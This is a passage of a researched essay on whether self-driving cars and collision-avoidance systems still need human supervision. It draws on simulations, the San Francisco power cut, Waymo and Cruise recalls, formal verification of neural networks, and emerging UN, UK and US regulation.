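| 1% | 100 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

With the same skill, the operator prevents a fifth of the harm in the first row and more than doubles it in the last. The break-even point is an error rate of about 0.5%.

The formula treats all harmful outcomes as equally bad. If the errors the supervisor corrects would have done five times as much harm as his bad overrides do, the break-even point falls to about 0.1%. To justify removing its supervisors on the basis of premise 3, a company would have to measure all of this, including how bad each kind of mistake is.

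### Pilots who respond late

In his simulations of TCAS II and ACAS Xa, Stroeve varied the pilots as well as the systems. The standard simulated pilot always responds, five seconds after the first instruction and two and a half seconds after any later one. Stroeve compared this pilot with three whose delay and strength of response varied. One always responds, one decides only once whether to respond, and one may change that decision with each new instruction.

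Stubborn pilots and pilots who could reconsider had a 10% chance of ignoring the first instruction. With standard pilots, at most 0.4% of the encounters in any set still ended in a near-collision. The figure was between 1.0% and 2.1% with stubborn pilots, and between 0.1% and 0.9% with pilots who could reconsider. Stroeve's finding that pilots matter far more than the choice of system is based on these differences.

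Some of this follows from the assumptions. If two stubborn pilots each ignore their instructions 10% of the time, both do so in 1% of encounters, and nothing keeps the aircraft apart in those cases. The pilots' results would have been much better if the assumed rate had been lower.

A slow response from a pilot can be more dangerous than no response, as one simulated encounter shows. Two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa miss each other by 659 feet if both pilots respond in the standard way. If the second pilot does nothing, the software tells the first to climb instead, and they miss by 450 feet. But if the second pilot responds slowly, the aircraft nearly collide. The software has already sent the first aircraft upwards, and it tells the second pilot to descend when he has only just begun to level off.

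This is a good argument for letting the autopilot carry out the instructions, as some Airbus aircraft can. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, because the simulated pilots can only follow an instruction or fail to follow it. They can't look out of the window, notice that the instruction is wrong and do something better. The simulations leave out the formula's c, so they can't measure how many of the system's errors real pilots would catch.

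### Watching a car that is usually right

A pilot at least hears an instruction, but often nothing alerts the driver of a supervised car when the car makes a mistake, because the software has not detected it. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect that the car will need no intervention on most trips, yet the driver has to keep watching.

People are bad at monitoring automated systems for long periods. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Better automation makes monitoring harder, since there is even less to see.

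Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median driver took about four and a half seconds after watching the road and about six after reading, and the slowest took more than 20 seconds. People would presumably react faster in an emergency, but these drivers were also prompted to take over. In the example of the double-parked van, the car and the oncoming driver approach each other at 20 metres a second, so they would cover 90 of the 130 metres between them in four and a half seconds.

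In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver might well have caught the error.

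Suppose inattention cuts the share of errors the supervisor catches from a half to a tenth. The break-even error rate then rises from 0.5% to about 2.4%. A car that errs in 1% of hazards would have 112 harmful outcomes per 10,000 with the supervisor and 100 without, so premise 3 would be true for that car.

But that wouldn't mean the car should drive alone. A car that errs in 1% of hazards may be much worse than an ordinary human driver, in which case premise 2 is false and the human should be driving. The difficult stage in development is when the car still needs supervision but errs so rarely that nobody can watch it properly.

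### Help on request

A person doesn't have to watch every decision to be useful. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 hazards are strange, and that the machine errs in 20% of those but in only 0.1% of the rest. With the original figures for the human, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Harmful outcomes per 10,000 hazards |
|---|---|
| No human | 30 |
| Human supervises everything | 38 |
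| Human helps only with the 100 strange hazards | 22 |
| Same, but the car recognises only half of them as strange | 26 |

Premise 3 is true of a human who supervises everything, but not of one who helps on request. Helping on request depends on the car detecting when it needs help. If it misclassifies a cyclist as a shadow with high confidence, it won't request any.

In February 2026, the US senator Ed Markey wrote to seven companies that operate driverless cars to ask how they use remote assistance. According to his office, remote staff generally give guidance, approvals or clarifications and leave the driving to the software.

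Waymo says in *Advice, not control* that its assistants answer requests from its cars rather than monitoring them continuously, and that a car can use or reject the advice. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, similarly told Senator Markey's office that its trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. By contrast, the newsletter Changing Lanes reports that people at the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide drive the cars remotely.

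Waymo puts the median delay between its cars and its US staff at about 150 milliseconds each way. A car moving at 10 metres a second therefore travels 3 metres while an image goes out and a command comes back, not counting the time a person needs to decide. That delay is tolerable for deciding whether a lane is closed, but less so for avoiding a cyclist.

Letting the car reject advice should reduce h, the harm from bad interventions. It also means that the car can reject good advice.

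Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. That is one for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are in service at once. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines, and a team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. Waymo has not said how often the cars need help, which matters more than the ratio.

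### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a confirmation request to a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

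A queue like this can build up quickly. If 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, together they can handle 40 requests a minute. At 38 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 60 a minute, 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait another five minutes.

City officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stoppages, not cars. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the area, so some must have stalled more than once. If most of the stoppages happened at dark junctions, there was about one for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed.

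Waymo told KQED that its staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had to move two more. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to SFCTA. At least once, emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching anyone at Waymo, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

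An advocate of full autonomy could fairly claim this as evidence for premise 3, since the cars were waiting for humans. Waymo's remedy also lends the premise some support, because the company is giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Whether this makes the junctions safer depends on how often a human's answer had stopped a car from pulling out at the wrong moment, and Waymo gives no figure for that in its account.

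But a human driver in each car would not have had to queue for an answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says that a system arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it simply pauses in an active lane while it waits for help, which a human driver would not do. He also speculates that assistants may have reached some cars whose software then rejected all their recommendations. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether this happened. If it did, adding more assistants would not have freed those cars.

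### The cost of waiting

Supporters of rapid deployment reply that delay also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known argument for this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the sale of automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not reduce long-term deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

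RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of driving in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives.

Very little of the benefit of introducing self-driving cars early comes from the first cars being slightly safer. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars that are 10% safer did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent about 370 deaths a year. Cars that are 90% safer and do 80% of the driving would prevent nearly 27,000. The case for starting early therefore depends on the assumption that cars improve faster, and spread sooner, if people can buy them before they are very good.

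That is plausible, but supervised cars also accumulate miles. Unlike driverless cars, they produce a record of when a driver thought the software was wrong, which developers can use for training. RAND's argument is therefore a better reason to put automated cars on the road early than to remove the human driver early.

Kalra herself warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths. She thought the right time to start was probably when the vehicles were between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said this had not influenced the work.

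### Eight hundred cars with the same fault

Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but the cars in a fleet share software, so they can fail together. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If the cars stall independently, there will be one or two stalled cars in the city on many days and practically never ten. If they all stall together on one day in 1,000, the average number of stalled cars per day is the same, but an ambulance will have far more trouble getting around 800 stalled cars than one.

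Someone who accepts premise 1 should count this extra harm, even if it does not yet appear in the crash record. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. The December power cut also affected mobile networks, and a car without a connection can't request help. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

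Human supervision protects against shared faults only if there are enough humans. A driver in every car would be enough, at least while those drivers were awake and attentive. A small group of remote assistants can become another shared point of failure, as it did in San Francisco.

### Who can order the cars off the street

During the power cut, city officials asked residents to stay off the streets so that emergency crews could get through. Waymo then suspended its service in the area, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. A car can use its sensors to work out whether a dark junction is safe to cross, but it can't use them to detect that the city needs the road for fire engines.

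Engineers can supply such information, as Waymo is now doing with power cuts, but only if they anticipate that the cars will need it. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's cars, now in 15 US cities, keep encountering situations for which they have no prepared response. A person who knows the city can sometimes respond sensibly the first time such a situation arises. Smith makes a similar point about emergency planning, where local officials are often among the best informed but least powerful people.

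Authority also bears on premise 1. San Francisco expects Waymo's cars to respect the boundaries that emergency services draw around an incident. If the only aim were to minimise expected harm, a car should stay inside the boundary if it calculated that staying would do less harm. Most people would want it to leave anyway, because the fire chief is responsible for the scene and answers to the city for her decisions. The UN rules require only that there be no unreasonable risk, so they allow a city to accept slightly more average harm in return for control.

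A defender of premise 1 can object that this control causes deaths. In the first table, keeping a supervisor in a car with an error rate of 0.1% leads to 16 more harmful outcomes per 10,000 hazards, which is a lot of harm to accept for the feeling that somebody is in charge. But that supervisor can overrule the car at every hazard, while a fire chief who can close a street to robotaxis might use that power a few times a month. Even if she is sometimes wrong, she has far fewer chances to do harm.

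## Whether failures can be foreseen and corrected

A company that removes its human supervisors, or limits them to rare interventions, needs to know where its software will fail and how to repair it. Critics of learned planners doubt that either is possible, because nobody can predict what a large network will do. But "predictable" can mean several things:

- A system is repeatable if the same input always produces the same output.
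- It is foreseeable if an engineer can work out in advance what it will do in a given situation.
- It is stable if it fails at a steady rate, such as twice in every million miles.

Learned driving decisions are almost as repeatable as those made by written rules. A network's parameters normally stay fixed while a car drives, so the same camera images will produce the same path, apart from tiny rounding differences. Some planners start from random numbers, but engineers can store those numbers and replay the decision.

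Moving from written rules to learned decisions does the most harm to engineers' ability to foresee failures. An engineer can read the 160-metre threshold in a written rule, but she has to find a learned planner's threshold by experiment. Failures are also hard to foresee in very long lists of rules, as the engineers who maintained TCAS discovered, so a system's size matters as well as whether it was written or learned.

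A system's failure rate can be stable even when its individual failures can't be foreseen. Nobody knows which Waymo car will have the next injury crash, but the company's advantage over human drivers has stayed roughly constant as its mileage has grown. That stability is enough for an insurer, but it lasts only while the software and the conditions it operates in stay much the same, and companies keep changing both.

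### Proving something about every gap at once

Engineers can sometimes prove facts about a network's behaviour that they can't foresee by reading the network. Such a proof covers every input in a range, rather than the single input covered by a test.

Imagine a toy network for the street with the double-parked van. Its only input is g, the gap to the oncoming car in metres. Its output, y, is the cost of passing minus the cost of waiting, so the car waits whenever y is positive:

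y = max(0, 160 − g) − ½ max(0, g − 100)

Each "max" is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks. It leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the car waits at every gap up to 130 metres. Up to 100 metres, the second unit is off and y = 160 − g, which is at least 60. Between 100 and 130 metres, both units are on and y = 210 − 1.5g, which is at least 15. These two calculations prove that the car waits at every gap in the range, even though there are infinitely many.

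The trouble is that each unit can be on or off, so two units have at most four combinations, but 300 have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

Aviation researchers had a practical reason to attempt proofs at that size. The tables for ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, took up a lot of memory. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in about a thousandth of the space. They penalised errors more heavily in training if the errors could change which advisory ranked best.

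Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) then examined 45 networks of this kind in *Reluplex*. Each had five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Their program avoids checking most of the 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units by putting off the choice for each unit as long as it can. They proved, for example, that when another aircraft is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching, the networks they checked never produce an advisory that no action is needed. The program found a counterexample to another property, and one check ran out of time.

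These proofs cover only the advice and don't show that drones that follow it will never collide, because that also depends on the sensors and on how both aircraft move.

Networks that plan street driving are far bigger than those in ACAS Xu. The small version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo has 2 billion parameters, about 150,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues showed that the worst-case difficulty of proving that a network behaves as required probably grows exponentially with its number of units. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN can handle image networks with millions of parameters, but they usually prove something narrower, such as that slight changes to one picture don't alter the network's answer. In their 2026 survey, Shen and colleagues still list limited safety guarantees as a weakness of planners that learn their decisions directly.

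The other problem is stating what to prove, and faster computers won't solve it. For ACAS Xu, "straight ahead" is a range of angles, but nobody has a formula that picks out every possible camera image with a cyclist in it. The aviation researchers could also look up the intended answer in the original table, whereas no such table exists for street driving.

### The table was hard to verify too

Optimised logic isn't necessarily easier to verify than a network. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* examines the ACAS X table, which divides the possible encounters into 29,212,664 regions, too many for a direct proof. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead worked out when each advisory would be safe, without using the table, and then compared the table with their results.

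Suppose two level aircraft at the same altitude approach head-on at a combined 400 metres a second. The system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. She takes five seconds to respond, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravitational acceleration until she reaches that rate. She is 100 feet above the other aircraft about 10.6 seconds after the instruction. To avoid a near-collision, the aircraft must therefore be at least 4.4 kilometres apart when she receives it. If the system's table first gave the instruction at 4 kilometres, comparing the two distances would show that it came too late.

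Jeannin and colleagues found advisories in the version they examined that conflicted with their safety theorem. Their method doesn't require anyone to understand why the table gives a particular advisory, so engineers could apply it to a learned function too.

An earlier proof assumed that the other aircraft would fly straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped that assumption and treated the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may do the wrong thing. They still had to limit how sharply the other aircraft could manoeuvre, because nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft.

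### When the mix of situations changes

Proofs and tests cover the situations that engineers thought of. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets in use, and it can raise the failure rate without any change to the software. The overall rate is

R = Σ qᵢfᵢ

- qᵢ is the share of miles driven in situation i.
- fᵢ is the number of failures per mile in that situation.

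Suppose a car fails once in a million miles on open freeway and once in a thousand miles near lane closures. If 0.01% of its miles are near closures, it fails about 1.1 times per million miles overall. If the company then extends its night service during the roadworks season, that share might rise to 1%, and the car would fail about 11 times per million miles.

An engineer who knew both failure rates could foresee this, but she may have no good estimate of the rate for closures if the training data contained hardly any. Written rules have the same weakness, as the Predictive Driver Model's low score on interPlan showed. Whoever writes a rule can at least list its assumptions, such as RSS's upper limit on how hard the car in front will brake.

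In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) tried to make a car detect unfamiliar situations. They trained several networks on the same recordings. The networks tend to rate possible paths similarly in familiar scenes and differently in strange ones, so the car can choose a path that is acceptable even by the lowest rating, or ask a human if the ratings differ too much. This helped in some unfamiliar situations. It can't help when all the networks are wrong in the same way, which is a real danger because they learned from the same data.

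### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Planners that describe the scene in words may not make mistakes easier to foresee, because a planner may produce the description and the path from the same images without the description influencing the path. If the planner outputs a sentence stating that the lane ahead is closed, an engineer would expect the car to leave the lane, but it might not.

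Researchers can investigate whether a driving model's written reasoning affects its plans by removing the reasoning and measuring what changes. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song and colleagues (2025) found that removing it barely affected their models' planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. Those models seem to have planned mostly by continuing what the car was already doing.

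NVIDIA reported in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning had improved the consistency between its model's reasoning and its actions by 37%. This is useful because a monitor can then treat a mismatch as a warning. But consistency doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the action. A planner that always slows down near orange cones could output "workers ahead" every time and be consistent for years, then fail to slow down for workers who had no cones around them.

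After a crash, investigators should treat the planner's sentence explaining its decision as a hypothesis. People also give mistaken accounts of why they did something, but engineers can rerun the planner with the sentence altered to see whether its decision changes.

### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then GM's robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

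Cruise recalled 950 cars and told NHTSA that the collision-detection software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. The car was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact, which is usually a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it should have stayed still. A hand-written rule that relied on the same wrong classification would make the same mistake, so the case is poor evidence against learning in particular.

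Cruise estimated that, without a fix, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test driving could easily miss a fault that shows up so rarely. Someone who asked what the car would do with a person underneath it might have found the fault much sooner.

### Cones and floodwater

Waymo has had more trouble with closed freeway lanes, which it describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

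Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Waymo said the cause may have been a failure to recognise a work zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

The wrong priority is the kind of fault an engineer could create by swapping two rules in a rulebook. If it came from a written weight, Waymo's engineers could find the weight and change it. If it came from training, they would need to retrain the network and check what else had changed. Waymo did not tell NHTSA which was the cause, or what the other hazards were.

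Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had software meant to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car on detecting a possible work zone. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury.

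On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported a new recall ten days later. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

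The June software did not end the problem. It is hard to tell whether the software reduced it, because these counts don't include the closures that the cars handled correctly. The autumn incidents may also have had a different cause.

In the formula for the failure rate, staying off freeways lowers q, the share of miles driven in the dangerous situation, but doesn't change f. Waymo took a similar approach to floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April 2026 an empty car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and continued at reduced speed. The flood washed it into a creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). The car had detected the hazard, so the mistake was its decision to slow down instead of stopping.

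The same day, Waymo added weather controls and made map changes that kept the fleet off faster roads at risk of flooding. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. Some of those streets may have been slower ones that the first restrictions did not cover.

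### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's unusually detailed chronology of the problem.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend |
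| Mid-September | The release is in wide use |
| 22 September | First known failure: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then passes it |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find a cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an early fix |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |

The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, so the car drove on. The feature had not caused this before the release. Waymo did not tell NHTSA whether either part was learned, but its engineers traced the behaviour, so the system was not completely opaque to them.

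Waymo's vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally after a software update. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents identified in its investigation, which had begun with NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), happened after 17 November 2025.

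This is less damning than it sounds, because the two periods are very different in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the following year contained perhaps 36 school weeks. If the cars met stopped buses equally often in each school week, a fix that prevented 70% of the failures would still be followed by more failures than came before it. The fleet has also grown. If the number of encounters per week doubled, the same would be true even of a fix that prevented 85% of the failures.

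At least one later failure came from a remote assistant's error rather than from the software. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Improving the planner's predictions would not have corrected that answer. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also shows that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

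Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. It received 12 in about seven weeks in autumn 2025. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in 20 school weeks. Later changes probably helped, unless police became less likely to issue citations. The first fix may have been inadequate and the present software much better.

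### How quickly a fleet can learn, and what would prove it

Defenders of learned systems can point out that written rules were hard to correct too. The correction in TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years, whereas Waymo took eight weeks to get from the first known school-bus failure to a fix in every car. Waymo also restricted driving near floods within a day, faster than anyone could change the habits of every human driver in a city.

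This is a strong argument for connected fleets, but a rule-based car can receive updates just as quickly. The same channel delivered the August release that caused the school-bus failures. Fast updates help only if engineers can tell whether the new version is better, and incident counts are a poor measure of that.

One way to test a fix is to count how many times cars meet the same situation afterwards without failing. Suppose a car wrongly passed one stopped bus in 500 before the fix. About 1,500 encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower, and about 15,000 would show that it is less than a tenth of the old one. If 3,000 cars each met one stopped bus a week, they would reach 15,000 encounters in five weeks.

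For each software version, Waymo could publish how many stopped buses and closed freeway lanes its cars encountered, how many they handled wrongly, and whether the car or a remote assistant made each mistake. It could also test the old and new versions on the recorded incidents in closed-loop simulation. Waymo should withhold some of those recordings from the engineers who write the fix, because a car can learn to stop for 12 particular buses and still fail to stop for others.

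## Whether regulators can supervise a learned system

Vehicle approval traditionally relies on samples. An inspector tests one set of brakes, and every car with the same brakes can then go on sale. This works for brakes because their performance changes smoothly with speed, so a car that stops in time from 50 and 100 km/h will also do so from 75. A learned planner, however, might wait when an oncoming car is 120 or 140 metres away but pull out at 130, and an inspector couldn't discover this by reading its parameters. The planner also keeps changing. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a cycle in which developers select useful recordings from the fleet, retrain the model and send the new version back to the cars. An update may therefore replace the approved network within two months.

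The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) points out that governments built one set of rules for human operators and another for vehicles, and that neither suits a vehicle driven by software. A human driving test can be short because the examiner can assume that someone who stops for one school bus will stop for the next, but nobody can safely assume that about a neural network.

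Authorities have four main alternatives to inspecting the design, and most combine several of them.

| Approach | What an inspector sees | What the maker must provide | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed tests | Behaviour in selected situations | A car or a simulator to test | Repeat the tests |
| Safety case | The maker's argument and evidence | The case itself, then reports from the road | Revise whatever relied on the old network |
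| Outcome standard | Crash rates beside a human benchmark | Crashes and miles driven | Start a new count, or argue that the old one still applies |
| Action after failures | Crash reports and answers to questions | Reportable crashes and known defects | Usually nothing until something goes wrong |

### Tests that a maker can rehearse

Prescribed tests are the easiest to explain to the public, but a manufacturer that knows them in advance can train its system for them. The International Transport Forum therefore recommends that authorities keep updating their scenarios and choose them at random. But passing 60 randomly chosen situations shows, with 95% confidence, only that a car fails in fewer than 5% of such situations. A car that mishandled one overtaking manoeuvre in 25 would be dangerous but could still pass.

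Simulation allows thousands of tests, but the inspector then has to trust the simulator. The draft UN rules of January 2026 set out how makers must establish the simulator's credibility. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objects that these requirements extend to the qualifications of individual staff. That objection has some merit, but somebody still needs to check whether the simulation includes events such as a cyclist falling off.

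According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's delegate told a UN working party in January that the Chinese regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. Under guidance that China's industry ministry issued in 2021, carmakers also need approval to add or update automated-driving functions over the air.

### What the UN voted for

The UN rules rely mainly on safety cases. They exist in two nearly identical versions because two treaties govern vehicle standards. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted for both on 24 June 2026. Parties to the 1958 agreement, such as Japan and the UK, recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026)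 explains that a country that votes for a rule under the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating it into national law, but may report that it cannot.

Regulation No. 185, the version for the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft and gives countries six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

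According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that wrote the rules told the UN vehicle forum that the rules depend more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles similarly supplement tests with documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk during its lifetime.

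In its safety case for a street with a double-parked van, a manufacturer might claim that its car passes cyclists without unreasonable risk. It might argue that the car pulls out only when it can still abandon the manoeuvre, and that a separate check enforces this. The evidence might include 100,000 simulated passes, a week on a test track and the fleet's record so far. An inspector who can't interpret the network can still challenge the argument by asking, for example, what happens if an oncoming driver is speeding, or whether the check uses the same cameras as the planner.

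This is a better use of an inspector's time than reading parameters, but it depends on the maker having told her about the weak points. Critics say that makers are grading their own work. The January draft requires an independent review of the safety case but, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants companies to be allowed to use their own staff, provided that they are organisationally separate from the developers, because qualified outsiders are scarce and would need access to trade secrets. But a reviewer is a weak safeguard if her employer loses money when she rejects the safety case.

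The approval authority can audit the maker and run its own tests. But a British paper from September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision.

Japan's October proposal on end-to-end driving lists three concerns about learned systems: limited visibility into their decisions, difficulty reproducing those decisions, and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. The rules already require cars to record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. If the recorder kept the sensor input, the software version and any random numbers the planner used, investigators could rerun most decisions, but they might still not know why the network made them. Japan wants countries to discuss whether end-to-end systems need requirements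 of their own. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029, and the systems may change several times before then.

### How careful is a careful driver?

The January draft also sets an outcome standard that requires a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also creates a licensing scheme, which the government planned to have fully working in the second half of 2027.

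This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, but nobody has measured how often careful drivers crash. Suppose their injury crash rate is half that of Waymo's human benchmark, or about 1.9 per million miles. Waymo, at 0.67, would easily meet the standard. A new company would have to drive about 1.6 million miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it did too. It would need permission to operate on the road before it could drive those miles without supervision.

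Proposed guidance on the UN rules lets manufacturers choose how to apply the standard, as long as they explain their method. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the guidance doesn't presume that any one approach is better. The choice of method could decide the result. For example, Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica crash covered the car's braking but not its approach to the school.

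The Alliance for Automotive Innovation criticises the standard for lacking an objective measure and would prefer to rely on the absence of "unreasonable risk", but that phrase has no numerical definition either. The Alliance also opposes a clause under which the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because sensors can be obscured and other people are unpredictable. The objection about sensors is fair, but the one about other people is weaker because the clause prohibits causing collisions, not being involved in them, which is close to the aim of RSS.

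The International Transport Forum warns that simple comparisons of crash rates can miss changes in who bears the risk. A fleet could injure more cyclists than careful drivers do and still meet the standard overall, if it injured far fewer people in cars.

### Acting after a crash

The United States has no approval step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect appears. Federal standards must be objective and measurable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that NHTSA has acknowledged that the data and methods needed for such a standard on automated driving do not yet exist. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 existing standards apply to unconventional vehicles. That may help manufacturers show that a car without a steering wheel conforms, but those standards were not designed to assess how well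 software drives.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027. Until binding rules exist, NHTSA's main regular source of information is its crash-reporting order. It has applied to renew the order for three years in a streamlined form meant to focus on safety-critical information.

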